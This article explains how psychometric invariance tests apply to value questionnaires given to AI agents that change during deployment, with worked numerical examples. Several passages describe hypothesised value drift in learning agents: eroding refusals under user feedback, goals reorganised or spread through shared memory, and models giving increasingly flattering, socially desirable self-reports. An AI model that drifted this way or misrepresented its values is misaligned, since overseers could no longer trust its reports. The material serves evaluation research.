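# Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of Value Instruments in Evolving AI Agents

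## Evolving agents, value questionnaires and what a changed score can mean

A questionnaire has longitudinal measurement invariance when the link between the attribute it measures and a respondent's answers stays the same each time the respondent fills it in. The concept comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological attributes. Psychologists developed it for people, whose understanding of a question can change between surveys. It applies equally to AI agents that keep memories or learn skills after release, because such an agent can answer the same questions many times and be in a different state each time.

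Take an agent that looks after the software of a small company. On the day of its release a researcher gives it a questionnaire about values. One item describes a person in a single sentence, "It's very important to him to help the people dear to him", and the agent has to rate how similar this person is to itself on a scale from 1 to 6. It chooses 4, "moderately like me". After six months of work it gets the same item again and chooses 5, "like me". (The agent is invented. The sentence is a real item for measuring benevolence in people, and Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, print it among the items they analysed.)

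Perhaps the agent now gives more weight to helping those close to it. This change in what it treats as important would be value drift.

The agent's values may have stayed the same while its interpretation of the item changed. At release, it read "the people dear to him" as referring to a stranger's family. Its notes are now full of the four colleagues it works with every day, and it may take the phrase to include people like them. If so, it has answered a different question, even though the wording is the same.

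The agent may instead be using the scale differently. Suppose a manager told the agent in its second month to stop hedging, and the agent stored the advice. It will then tend to choose "like me" over "moderately like me" on any item, including items about wealth or obedience. Psychologists call this kind of habit response bias.

Chance can produce the same step from 4 to 5. Language models usually draw their output at random from a probability distribution, so the same agent, asked twice in the same minute, might answer 4 once and 5 the other time. Averaging many answers from each date reduces the effect of chance, but it can't show whether the agent's values, its reading of the question or its use of the scale changed, since any of these would move the average.

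### What changes in an evolving agent

An AI agent can change through use. This departs from the usual picture of a language model, in which the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed after training and every conversation starts from the same point. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts such changes into three levels, according to where they occur. At the in-context level, information builds up over the turns of one session and is lost when the session ends. At the storage level, the agent writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory or a folder of skills, and reads from it in later sessions, without changing its weights. At the parameter level, experience alters the weights themselves or the way the system's parts fit together. One agent can combine all three. The scheme covers only adaptation that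 happens by itself through use, so it excludes new model versions and one-off fine-tuning, where somebody decides on the change.

Two recent systems store ordinary text about how to do tasks. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) reproduces the prompt that turns the record of a successful task into memory. The model must first think about why the attempt worked and then write at most three memory items, each with a title, a description of when to use it and one to three sentences of advice. The prompt excludes names and literal values from the task so that the advice will carry over to similar tasks. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a coding model edits a skill text of at most 360 characters over twelve rounds while its weights stay fixed. Neither store is about values. But retrieved text enters the model's context, so general advice, such as the one against hedging,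 could be there when a questionnaire item arrives, depending on how the system selects memories.

Changes to an agent's weights are harder to inspect than changes to its memory store. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Someone can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

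Pacchiardi and colleagues put all three levels into one notation. They write $z_{s,t}$ for the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state includes whatever experience may have altered: earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. When an input $x$ comes in, the system's output is a draw from

$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x),$$

a probability distribution over everything the system could produce, given its state and the input. After each turn the state moves on, in a way that depends on the input, the system's own output and the feedback it got. In a frozen system the state never leaves its starting point $z_{0,0}$, and the distribution depends on $x$ alone. For the agent in the example, $x$ is the sentence about the people dear to him and is identical on both dates. The state is different, so the probability of a 5 might have gone from 0.3 to 0.7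 although nobody touched the questionnaire. Answering the items is an experience too, and may itself move the state, which is one reason to measure a saved copy of the agent, a checkpoint, and leave the working agent alone.

The state is far too large to compare directly across dates, so Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by a much smaller behavioural profile of what it can do (capabilities) and what it tends to do (propensities). They compare this to the way psychologists describe a person by fairly stable traits, without going through the person's genes and past. They exclude factual knowledge from the profile because a stored billing record, for example, affects behaviour in particular cases but is not a general disposition. A change in either knowledge or propensity is a change in $z$, and either can raise the score on the benevolence item from 4 to 5. The agent may have learned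 who its colleagues are and recall them when it reads the word "dear", or it may have become more inclined to help them.

Researchers want to follow values through deployment because the tests that developers run before release describe the agent only as it was then. In one of the Oxford scenarios, the coding assistant learns from what satisfies its users. Many users who push back against a refusal have a legitimate purpose, and over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series of posts on agents that learn in use, gives three routes by which values could change. First, a job may reward the wrong things, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their hours, whereas developers choose training data with some care. Second, an agent that notices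 conflicts among its goals may reorganise them under a simpler principle, and if it has a lasting memory, the conclusion lasts beyond the session. Third, where many copies share a memory, a value that one of them has picked up can spread to the rest. According to the same post, evaluators will struggle to imitate months of accumulated memory before release, so they cannot simply test for all these changes in advance.

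These are arguments about what could happen. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, considered the stronger hypothesis that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and imperfect tests. They called the evidence mixed and thought the hypothesis was probably false for the agents of the time, but left it open for more powerful ones. A changed score in month six therefore doesn't establish drift. Testing for drift requires an instrument whose scores mean the same thing on both dates.

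### Schwartz's circle and the PVQ-RR

Most of this literature borrows its instrument from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose model of values predominates in research on people. Schwartz defines a value as a broad goal that applies across situations, guides a person's life and varies in importance from one person to another. His original 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range of values more finely, into 19. Benevolence, for example, became caring (devotion to the welfare of one's own group) and dependability (being someone the group can rely on). The item about the people dear to him belongs to caring.

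The theory also claims that the values form a circle, like the colours on a colour wheel. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a single action can serve both. A night out, for example, can satisfy both stimulation and hedonism. Values on opposite sides conflict, so someone who pursues stimulation will usually have to give up some security. The theory specifies the order of the values around the circle but not the distances between them.

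The circle helps interpret a changed score because it makes some patterns of change more plausible than others. If caring had actually become more important to the agent, we would expect power and achievement, which lie opposite it on the circle, to fall relative to it. If all 19 values rose together, a change in how the agent uses the scale would be a more likely explanation. This reasoning assumes that a language model's answers follow the circle, which must be tested because results from people don't establish it.

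The current questionnaire for the 19 values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) describes its 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes in one sentence what a person finds important, and the respondent rates how similar they are to that person on a scale with six labelled steps. Only the two lowest steps, "not like me at all" (1) and "not like me" (2), express unlikeness. The other four express increasing likeness, from "a little like me" (3) to "very much like me" (6), with the agent's two answers at 4 and 5. Schwartz designed the scale this way because people tend to think it desirable to hold values and so choose ratings towards the upper end, where finer steps are needed.

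The questionnaire never uses the word "values", which suits respondents who have never put theirs into words. The instructions ask respondents to compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, to keep their attention on the portrait's goal. Some of the design choices are awkward for an agent. The questionnaire comes in male and female versions to match the respondent, and it is not obvious which one an agent should get. The labels for 4 and 5 differ only by the word "moderately", which a model may add or drop for reasons of style.

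The researcher averages the three answers for each value, then usually centres the score by subtracting the respondent's average over all 57 items, to offset differences in how people use the scale. Suppose the agent's three caring answers averaged 4 at release and its overall average was 3. Six months later every answer is one point higher, so the averages are 5 and 4. The raw caring score has risen by a point, but the centred score is still 1. Centring removes the change in scale use completely here, but only because the shift was the same on every item. If the agent had developed a habit of rating only the flattering items higher, the centred scores would still be distorted. Centring would also hide a genuine rise in the importance of everything. Some researchers criticise the practice even in studies of people, and for that reason *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*,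 which scores the PVQ-RR this way, repeats its tests with uncentred scores.

### From an answer to the attribute behind it

Nobody can observe the importance of caring directly, in a person or in an agent. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, explain the same difficulty with depression, which a researcher infers from signs such as poor sleep, changes of mood and weight gain. An attribute of this kind is a latent variable: an unobserved quantity that researchers assume in order to explain why the answers to several items vary together. The standard model connects it to the answer on each item in one line:

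x = intercept + loading × latent variable + residual

Here x is the answer, though it stood for the question in the notation of the three levels. The intercept is the expected answer when the latent variable is zero. Researchers set this zero point by convention, commonly at the average of a reference group. Fischer and Karl link the intercept to response bias, because a respondent with a high intercept gives higher answers than the latent variable alone would predict. The loading is how many scale points the answer rises when the latent variable rises by one unit. The residual is everything else that affects this one answer.

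Invented numbers show why the agent's 5 is hard to interpret. In each row after the first, only one term has changed since release.

| What changed | Intercept | Loading | Latent variable | Residual | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (at release) | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The importance of caring | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.25 | 0 | 5 |
| The baseline answer to the item | 4.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
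| How strongly the item responds to caring | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Chance | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Estimating the four unknown terms takes several items and many sets of answers, because a single answer cannot determine them. The terms do not match the three readings one for one. A change in how the agent uses the scale usually appears in the intercept. A change in how it interprets an item can appear in the loading, if the item is now more or less closely related to caring. It can also appear in the intercept, if the item has only become easier to agree with.

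Over many answers the residual averages out to zero, and what remains is the equation that Jak and Jorgensen (2017), in *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability*, give for comparing groups: the mean answer equals the intercept plus the loading times the mean of the latent variable. Put two dates in place of two groups and subtract. If the intercept and the loading are the same on both dates, the intercept cancels, and

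change in mean answer = loading × change in mean latent variable.

If both terms are equal on the two occasions, a one-point rise in the score, with the numbers in the table, reflects only a rise of 1.25 in the importance of caring. Otherwise, the difference between the two means can mix a change in that importance with a change in how the questionnaire measures it. Researchers test for this equality in stages, from the general pattern of the loadings to the finer terms of the equation.

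People fail such tests too, sometimes after experiences that look like just the kind of thing one would want to measure. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, report a study of soldiers who filled in a scale of posttraumatic stress before and after the wars in Afghanistan or Iraq. The link between stress and answers had shifted so much that comparing the two sets of scores was virtually impossible, and the researchers who ran the study advised treating them as measures of separate constructs. (A construct is the attribute that an instrument is meant to measure.)

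Even when the link is stable, the measurement can be unreliable. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is free of error, or true variance divided by true plus error variance. Suppose the latent variable has a variance of 1, and an item has a loading of 0.8 and a residual variance of 0.5. The reliability of that item alone is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.5), or about 0.56. By the formula that Jak and Jorgensen use for whole scales, three such items together reach 5.76 / (5.76 + 1.5), or about 0.79, which is a good reason to use three portraits per value. The PVQ-RR is reasonably reliable in people. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliabilities from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for universalism–nature, the value of protecting the environment. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 53,472 people, 15 of the 19 values were reliable in the vast majority of groups.

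Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. *STONIC* (2026), a scheme for profiling the values of language models, adopts from earlier work the requirement that researchers name the construct, its proxy, the procedure that turns the proxy into numbers, and the scope of the claim. For the agent, the construct might be the importance of caring, the proxy its self-description, the procedure three portraits with a six-point scale, and the scope this one agent in its office job. Each step from one to the next needs its own support. The choice of construct also needs support, because Schwartz and colleagues base the values in their theory partly on people's needs as biological organisms, and an AI agent is not a biological organism.

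A score can be highly reliable and still invalid, because the formula for reliability counts whatever the items share as true variance. If a set of checkpoints differ only in how strongly they lean towards flattering answers, the three caring items will rise and fall together across the checkpoints, and reliability will be high even though the score tracks flattery rather than caring. Equal intercepts and loadings would not expose the problem either, because a habit that lifts all three items in proportion to their loadings has the same effect on the scores as a rise in the latent variable. Language models may well have such a habit. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models moved towards the socially desirable end of personality scales, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they worked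 through more items. The context that builds up while a model answers a questionnaire is enough to produce that shift, without a memory store or new weights.

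## The tests for invariance over time, step by step

The usual definition of measurement invariance comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. For a questionnaire that someone answers on several occasions, the definition requires that

$$F(X \mid \text{latent value},\ \text{occasion}) = F(X \mid \text{latent value}).$$

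X stands for the answers and F for their probability distribution. Meredith wrote the equation for groups that differ in sex, age or some other attribute, and here the occasion replaces that attribute. If we already know how important caring is to the agent, knowing the date should not improve our prediction of its answers.

Suppose caring is equally important to the agent at release and in month six, but the probability that it answers "like me" or higher has risen from 0.3 to 0.7. This violates invariance, whatever the cause. So do changes that leave the average answer the same, for example if the answers become more scattered or the agent stops using one of the six options. The latent value itself may change by any amount without violating invariance.

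Invariance always concerns a particular comparison. As Meredith points out, a test can be invariant with respect to one attribute and not another. The PVQ-RR might measure an agent's values the same way before and after six months of office work, but stop doing so when the agent acquires a skill for writing advertisements.

Researchers can't check the equation directly because they can't observe the latent value, so they assume a factor model and test whether its parameters stay the same. Most of them do this across groups of people. According to *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, studies that follow people over time often skip the test and just compare the means.

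### The factor model with dates

With a subscript i for the item and t for the occasion, the equation for an answer becomes

$$x_{it} = \nu_{it} + \lambda_{it}\,\eta_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where ν is the intercept, λ the loading, η the latent variable and ε the residual. Write κ for the mean of the latent variable, φ for its variance and θ for the variance of a residual. The model then implies, on each occasion,

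- mean of item i = ν<sub>it</sub> + λ<sub>it</sub> κ<sub>t</sub>
- variance of item i = λ<sub>it</sub>² φ<sub>t</sub> + θ<sub>it</sub>
- covariance of items i and j = λ<sub>it</sub> λ<sub>jt</sub> φ<sub>t</sub>

An ordinary factor analysis uses only these means, variances and covariances. It is not obvious how to get enough sets of answers from a single agent to estimate them.

The latent variable has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to set both. The Change Lab's *Longitudinal Factor Analysis*, a tutorial with worked code, uses a common method. It sets the latent mean to 0 and the latent variance to 1 on the first occasion, then makes one item's loading and intercept equal on both occasions so that the second occasion has the same zero and unit. An item that researchers assume to be stable for this purpose is called an anchor item.

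**Configural invariance** is the lowest of the four levels. It requires the same number of latent variables on each date, with the same items loading on each of them. Meredith adds that corresponding loadings must have the same sign. For example, the item about the people dear to him might load with the other two caring items at release, but with the items about obeying rules in month six. The caring score in month six would then add up answers that no longer load on the same latent variable. Configural invariance is not enough to justify any comparison of scores, but it must hold before the other levels can be tested.

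With three items per value, as in the PVQ-RR, there is hardly anything to test at this level. On any one date, three items have three variances and three covariances, and a single factor has six parameters to reproduce them (three loadings and three residual variances), so it normally fits perfectly. *Longitudinal changes in occupational well-being*, a survey of employees in Switzerland and Germany, had this problem with its three-item scales and used the configural model only as a baseline for the stricter ones. A model that covers both dates is slightly more testable, because one covariance between the two latent variables must account for all six covariances between different items across the dates.

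**Metric invariance** adds equal loadings, so a one-unit change in the latent variable moves the answer to a given item by the same number of scale points on both dates. Cieciuch and colleagues explain that this is enough to compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients. *Developmental Dynamics of General and School-Subject-Specific Components of Academic Self-Concept, Academic Interest* adds that researchers may then examine rank-order stability. With forty agents, for example, they could study whether those that valued caring most at release still do six months later. They couldn't yet say whether the agents value caring more on average than they did at release, because the intercepts might have changed.

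**Scalar invariance** adds the requirement of equal intercepts, which allows researchers to compare latent means. Mackinnon, Curtis and O'Connor (2022), in *A Tutorial in Longitudinal Measurement Invariance and Cross-lagged Panel Models Using Lavaan*, compare a failure at this level to inflation. A score of 5 may stand for less than it used to, just as a hundred dollars is worth less today than a century ago. For instance, patients who become used to an illness may judge their health by new standards, which is a form of response shift. Psychologists dispute whether every comparison of means needs scalar invariance. If it holds, only a change in the latent mean can change the item means, and it must change them all in proportion to their loadings. The test for scalar invariance checks this proportionality.

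**Strict invariance** adds equal residual variances. Meredith considered it essential for anyone who uses test scores in practice. It matters, for example, when a decision depends on a cut-off. Suppose an operator suspends any checkpoint whose caring score falls below 3. Two checkpoints have the same latent value and an expected score of 3.5, but the residual standard deviation is 0.3 in the first and 0.6 in the second. If the residuals are normal, the operator will suspend the first about 5 per cent of the time and the second about 20 per cent of the time.

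Many articles call metric invariance "weak" and scalar invariance "strong".

### Why the same item may have correlated residuals

In most factor models, the residuals of different items are uncorrelated. When the same items are given at two dates, researchers let each item's residual correlate with its own residual at the other date. The item about the people dear to him, for example, has features unrelated to caring, such as the slightly old-fashioned word "dear". A checkpoint that rates this item a bit higher than its level of caring would predict will probably do so again in month six, because the wording hasn't changed.

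Answers to the same item in two waves can resemble each other for reasons specific to that item. If the model attributed this resemblance to the latent variables, caring would look more stable than it is. *A Tutorial on Cross Wave Measurement Invariance Testing with Item Factor Analysis* (Padgett, 2023) therefore treats two waves of data as one model with two correlated factors and lets each item's residual in one wave covary with its residual in the other. A comparison of men and women has no such correlations, because nobody is in both groups. The data need one row per respondent, with the answers from each date in separate columns.

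Mackinnon and colleagues set each item's residual covariance to the same value for every pair of days in their five-day example, which leaves far fewer parameters to estimate. Sometimes the covariances make little difference. In a tutorial, The Change Lab added four of them to a model of children's test scores, then dropped them because the residual correlations were between about −0.03 and 0.09 and the fit hardly changed.

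### Comparing one level with the next

Each level adds equality constraints to the previous model, so the models are nested. These constraints can never improve the fit, so researchers have to judge whether the constraints make it significantly or seriously worse.

The oldest measure is chi-square, which grows with the discrepancy between the observed means and covariances and those that the model implies. If the extra equalities are true, the increase in chi-square follows a known distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal the number of equalities added. The Change Lab's data come from 204 children who took four verbal tests from the Wechsler intelligence scale on two occasions. The configural model has a chi-square of 26.0 with 19 degrees of freedom. Equal loadings raise it to 41.9 with 22. The difference of 15.9 for three degrees of freedom would occur by chance only about once in 800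 samples, so metric invariance fails. (There are three new equalities and not four because one test was already the anchor.)

The estimates from the configural model suggest where invariance fails. With the loading of the information test set to 4.45 on both occasions, the loading of the similarities test barely changes, from 4.59 to 4.55. The loading of the vocabulary test falls from 5.04 to 4.10, and that of the comprehension test from 6.85 to 4.01. Comprehension has become a much weaker indicator of verbal ability relative to the information test.

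For a given discrepancy, chi-square grows roughly in proportion to the number of respondents. With 50 children and the same discrepancy in the loadings, the expected chi-square difference would have been about 6, short of the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. With 2,000 children it would have been well over 100. A researcher who collects few answers will therefore usually miss even a large discrepancy. AI agents can easily answer a questionnaire thousands of times, and with that many answers a researcher may reject invariance over a discrepancy too small to matter.

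Two other indices correct for this, at least in part:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}, \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df \times N}}.$$

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much the model improves on a baseline model, marked with a zero, in which no two items are related. A CFI of 1 indicates perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom and per respondent, with 0 indicating perfect fit. In the children's data, the baseline chi-square is 847.7 with 28 degrees of freedom. Requiring the loadings to be equal over time lowers the CFI from 0.991 to 0.976 and raises the RMSEA from 0.042 to 0.067.

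Padgett uses limits common in this literature. From one level to the next, the CFI should fall by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA should rise by no more than 0.01. The changes in the children's data exceed both limits. However, the BIC, which penalises additional parameters more heavily, does not favour either model, because it is 11,335.2 for both.

The tests disagree more in *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* (Van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues, 2013), which asked 570 Dutch psychologists and 504 psychiatrists how willing they were to implement a new payment policy. The model with equal loadings and intercepts fitted acceptably (CFI = 0.980, RMSEA = 0.064), and its CFI was 0.010 lower than the metric model's, which is right on the limit. But the chi-square difference test rejected equal intercepts (p = 0.003).

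In *Reciprocal associations among fear of failure, academic buoyancy, and academic procrastination* (2026), the scalar model for fear of failure lowered the CFI by only 0.007, and the study accepted it as invariant. By subtraction, chi-square rose by 35.5 for eight degrees of freedom, so the conventional chi-square difference test would decisively reject invariance. *Addressing challenges of validity and internal consistency of mental health measures* sets aside a significant chi-square difference (p = 0.045) for an anxiety symptom scale because the other indices looked excellent.

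These decisions may all be reasonable, but a researcher who can choose between indices after seeing the results also has some freedom to choose the conclusion. The fixed limits offer little protection, since they come from simulations with particular numbers of items and respondents that were not designed for repeated answers from a language model. It would help to choose the rule in advance and to report the size of the estimated changes in loadings and intercepts in scale points.

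For the configural level, Padgett uses a permutation test, which needs no fixed cutoff. The researcher randomly shuffles which answers are assigned to which wave, refits the model and records the fit, repeating this 10,000 times. If the real assignment fits worse than nearly all the shuffled ones, the structure probably differs between the waves. Padgett cites work by Jorgensen and colleagues in which this method controlled the false alarm rate better than chi-square or the usual fit indices did.

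### Thresholds for six-point answers

The model so far treats an answer as a continuous quantity, but the agent can only choose a whole number from 1 to 6. The standard solution assumes that a continuous tendency, x*, lies behind the answer, and that five cut points, called thresholds, divide it into six ranges, one for each option. For example, if x* lies between the third and fourth thresholds, the agent answers 4.

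Suppose x* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fourth threshold is at 0.52. The agent then answers 5 or 6 with a probability of 0.30. If the threshold moves down to −0.52, the probability becomes 0.70. The advice to stop hedging could have this effect, because "moderately like me" would cover a narrower range. A rise of 1.04 in the mean of x* would also give 0.70. The two changes affect the other answers differently, but averaging over the six options loses this information. A higher mean makes answers 1, 2 and 3 rarer. If only the fourth threshold moves, the agent gives those three answers as often as before, and some of its 4s become 5s.

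Thresholds largely replace intercepts. Adding the same constant to an item's intercept and all its thresholds has no observable effect, so researchers usually set the intercept to zero. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) therefore describes scalar invariance for these items as equality of loadings and thresholds.

Padgett follows Wu and Estabrook in testing the thresholds before the loadings. The tendency x* has no scale of its own, so if the thresholds are free, a researcher can make the loadings equal over time just by rescaling x* on one of the dates, which leaves nothing to test. Equal thresholds prevent this by fixing the scale. Other authors proceed differently, and *Implications of alternative parameterizations in structural equation models for longitudinal categorical variables* found conflicting advice in the literature about which parameters to fix.

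An item with only two response options, such as agree and disagree, has a single threshold, and changes in thresholds, loadings and intercepts become indistinguishable. The statistician Terrence Jorgensen explained this in reply to Starlinger (2026), who asked in *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance with Binary Data* how to test a scale of ADHD symptoms over five years. Jorgensen advised constraining all three kinds of parameter at once and comparing the result directly with the configural model. The ADHD items originally had more than two options, but the project had merged them because some answers were so rare. Reducing an agent's six-point answers to "like me" and "not like me" would create the same limitation.

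Thresholds also make strict invariance more important than for continuous scores, because the average answer can change just because the agent has become less consistent. If the agent with the fourth threshold at 0.52 keeps the same mean and thresholds but the standard deviation of x* doubles to 2, its probability of answering 5 or 6 rises from 0.30 to 0.40. It also gives more very low answers, but the two effects cancel out in the average only if the thresholds lie symmetrically around the mean. We have no reason to expect that symmetry in the PVQ-RR, which has two labels for unlikeness and four for likeness.

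Tse and colleagues conclude that comparing raw averages requires strict invariance when answers fall into ordered categories. Comparing latent means requires only scalar invariance if there are at least three categories. In their simulations, comparisons that ignored unequal residual variances produced false positives at rates such as 19.5 per cent, well above the 5 per cent that researchers normally accept. Of the 31 articles they reviewed from 2017 and 2018 that tested invariance on items of this kind, only 13 tested strict invariance. Most studies of language models report raw averages, so the strict requirement applies to them.

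### Partial and approximate invariance

Exact equality of every loading and intercept is a strict requirement, and real questionnaires often fail to meet it. Lai (2021) notes that researchers can still study change after a mild or moderate failure, because they can use a model to estimate the bias and adjust for it.

Under partial invariance, researchers keep most of the parameters equal and let the ones that have clearly changed differ between dates. To find these, they often use modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if one equality were dropped. By a common rule, a value's latent means remain comparable as long as at least two of its items have equal loadings and intercepts. One item may therefore change in a PVQ-RR value with three items, but none may change in a value with two. Having more items per value increases the chance of finding two stable ones, which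 is how Cieciuch and colleagues explain why a 40-item version of the questionnaire did better across Poland and Germany than a 21-item version.

This kind of adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Mackinnon and colleagues describe a study by Wetzel and others of more than 50,000 students between the 1990s and the 2010s. The study found that the items on leadership and vanity had not kept the same relation to narcissism. Once the model allowed for this, narcissism appeared to have fallen, whereas earlier research had suggested it was rising among young people.

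Searching for changed items usually takes many rounds of fitting and modifying the model, and with so many attempts some parameters will look unstable by chance. The rule of two stable items is also controversial, because someone has to decide which two items are stable.

Under approximate invariance, the researcher gives every difference between corresponding parameters a narrow Bayesian prior centred on zero. A prior variance of 0.01, for example, means a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts about 95 per cent of the prior probability for each difference between −0.2 and 0.2. This gives every parameter a little of what van de Schoot and colleagues call "wiggle room", but leaves none entirely free. They recommend this method when there are many small differences, and partial invariance when one or two items have changed a lot.

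The choice makes a considerable difference for the values questionnaire. Cieciuch and colleagues analysed answers from about 3,000 people in eight countries to the 57-item version of 2012, leaving out nine items that had performed poorly. An earlier analysis of the same data had found exact scalar invariance for only 10 of the 19 values. With its looser tolerance, the approximate method found approximate scalar invariance for all 19. Cieciuch and colleagues wanted more simulations to establish how large the prior variance may be.

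A further problem for agents is that the prior treats the differences as small random deviations that average to zero, whereas advice such as "stop hedging" would push all the items in the same direction. The model would then attribute most of the shift to the latent mean, where it would be indistinguishable from a change in values.

### A worked example

Take three caring items with loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. At release each has a mean of 4. Set the latent mean on that date to 0 and the latent variance to 1, so that all three intercepts are 4 too. The table gives the item means in month six after four different changes. (The numbers are invented, and the answers are continuous to keep the arithmetic simple.)

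| What changed | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Scale average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A: the latent mean rises by 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| B: the intercept of item 1 rises by 1.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| C: the intercepts rise by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| D: the loading of item 1 falls to 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In case A the agent values caring more, while in case B it doesn't, and one item has become easier to agree with. The scale average rises by 0.4 in both cases, so the average alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

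The item means separate A from B. Under scalar invariance, their changes must be in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.6, as they are in case A. In case B the changes are 1.2, 0 and 0. If a researcher forces equal intercepts on case B and weights each item equally, the best estimate of the rise in the latent mean is 0.6. The model then predicts changes of 0.6, 0.48 and 0.36, which are far off for every item. With enough data, the chi-square difference will show the misfit. A researcher who ignores it will report that caring rose by 0.6 when it didn't rise at all.

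The Dutch payment study contains a milder real case. On the four items, the psychiatrists' intercepts were lower than the psychologists' by 0.19, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.32. These are the differences between the raw item means, as expected from a model that sets both latent means to zero. The largest gap is on the item about making time for the policy, which correlates least with the other three. If psychiatrists differed only in their willingness, this item should have shown one of the smaller gaps, so they may have had less time.

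Case C is the difficult one because no test on these data can tell it apart from case A, however many answers the researcher collects. In case C, all three intercepts have risen and the importance of caring hasn't changed, but the item means are exactly those of case A. The variances and covariances are also the same, because shifts in the latent mean or the intercepts don't affect them.

The reason is that there is one unknown too many. Three item means have changed by known amounts, and the researcher wants to explain them with three changes in intercepts and one change in the latent mean, which we can call d. For any d whatever, the data fit perfectly if

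change in intercept of item i = change in mean of item i − λ<sub>i</sub> d.

With d = 0.5, the intercepts don't change, which is case A. Setting d = 0 gives case C. With d = 1, caring rises by one unit and the intercepts fall by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which produces the same table. Adding items doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown intercept. Bechger and Maris prove the corresponding point for tests with right and wrong answers, where the data determine the relative difficulty of the items but not the difficulty of any single item.

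Researchers have to assume that something is stable, so they choose an anchor item and assume that its intercept did not change. In case A, using item 1 as the anchor gives a d of 0.5 and leaves the other two intercepts unchanged. In case B, the same assumption gives a badly wrong result. Item 1's rise of 1.2 is read as a rise of 1.2 in caring, which implies that items 2 and 3 became harder to agree with, by 0.96 and 0.72. If item 2 is the anchor instead, caring is unchanged and item 1's intercept has shifted. Both accounts fit perfectly, so the item means show that invariance fails in case B, but which items appear to have changed depends on the anchor.

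Most people would say that item 1 changed, because one changed item is a simpler explanation than two. Methods without a named anchor, such as the one in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), still have the surplus unknown, so they need another assumption in place of the anchor. A natural one is that as few items as possible have changed. This assumption gives the right answer in cases A and B but the wrong one in case C, where an explanation with no changed intercepts fits the data but is false.

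How plausible case C is depends on the respondent. Three separate misreadings would produce shifts in exactly the ratio of the loadings only by coincidence. A single habit could produce them with little coincidence if the items that respond most strongly to caring are also the most flattering to agree with. An agent whose memory includes advice to sound warm towards colleagues might behave this way. The assumption of a stable item therefore needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as an experiment in which researchers add that advice to a copy of the agent and measure which item scores change.

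In case D the loading of item 1 falls from 1 to 0.5. Perhaps the agent now reads "the people dear to him" partly as a reference to its duties, so its answer depends less on caring. Because the latent mean is 0, no item mean changes. But the covariance between items 1 and 2 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and that between items 1 and 3 from 0.6 to 0.3, while that between items 2 and 3 stays at 0.48. The variance of item 1 also falls, unless a larger residual variance makes up for it. If the agent's caring had only become less variable, all three covariances would have fallen by the same proportion. A test of equal loadings detects this difference, which a comparison of average scores would miss.

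The changed loading distorts later comparisons. If caring rises by 0.5 after the change, item 1 rises by only 0.25, and the scale average rises by 0.32 instead of 0.4. A version of case C also applies to loadings. If all three loadings halve, the covariances fall to a quarter of their original values, as they would if the loadings stayed the same and the standard deviation of caring halved.

### What passing does not prove

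If a questionnaire passes all four levels, the tests have found no differences, but differences may still exist. With few respondents, the tests may have had little chance of detecting them, and case C would pass however many respondents there were. Meredith called the forms of invariance "idealizations" whose existence in real measurement can never be finally established.

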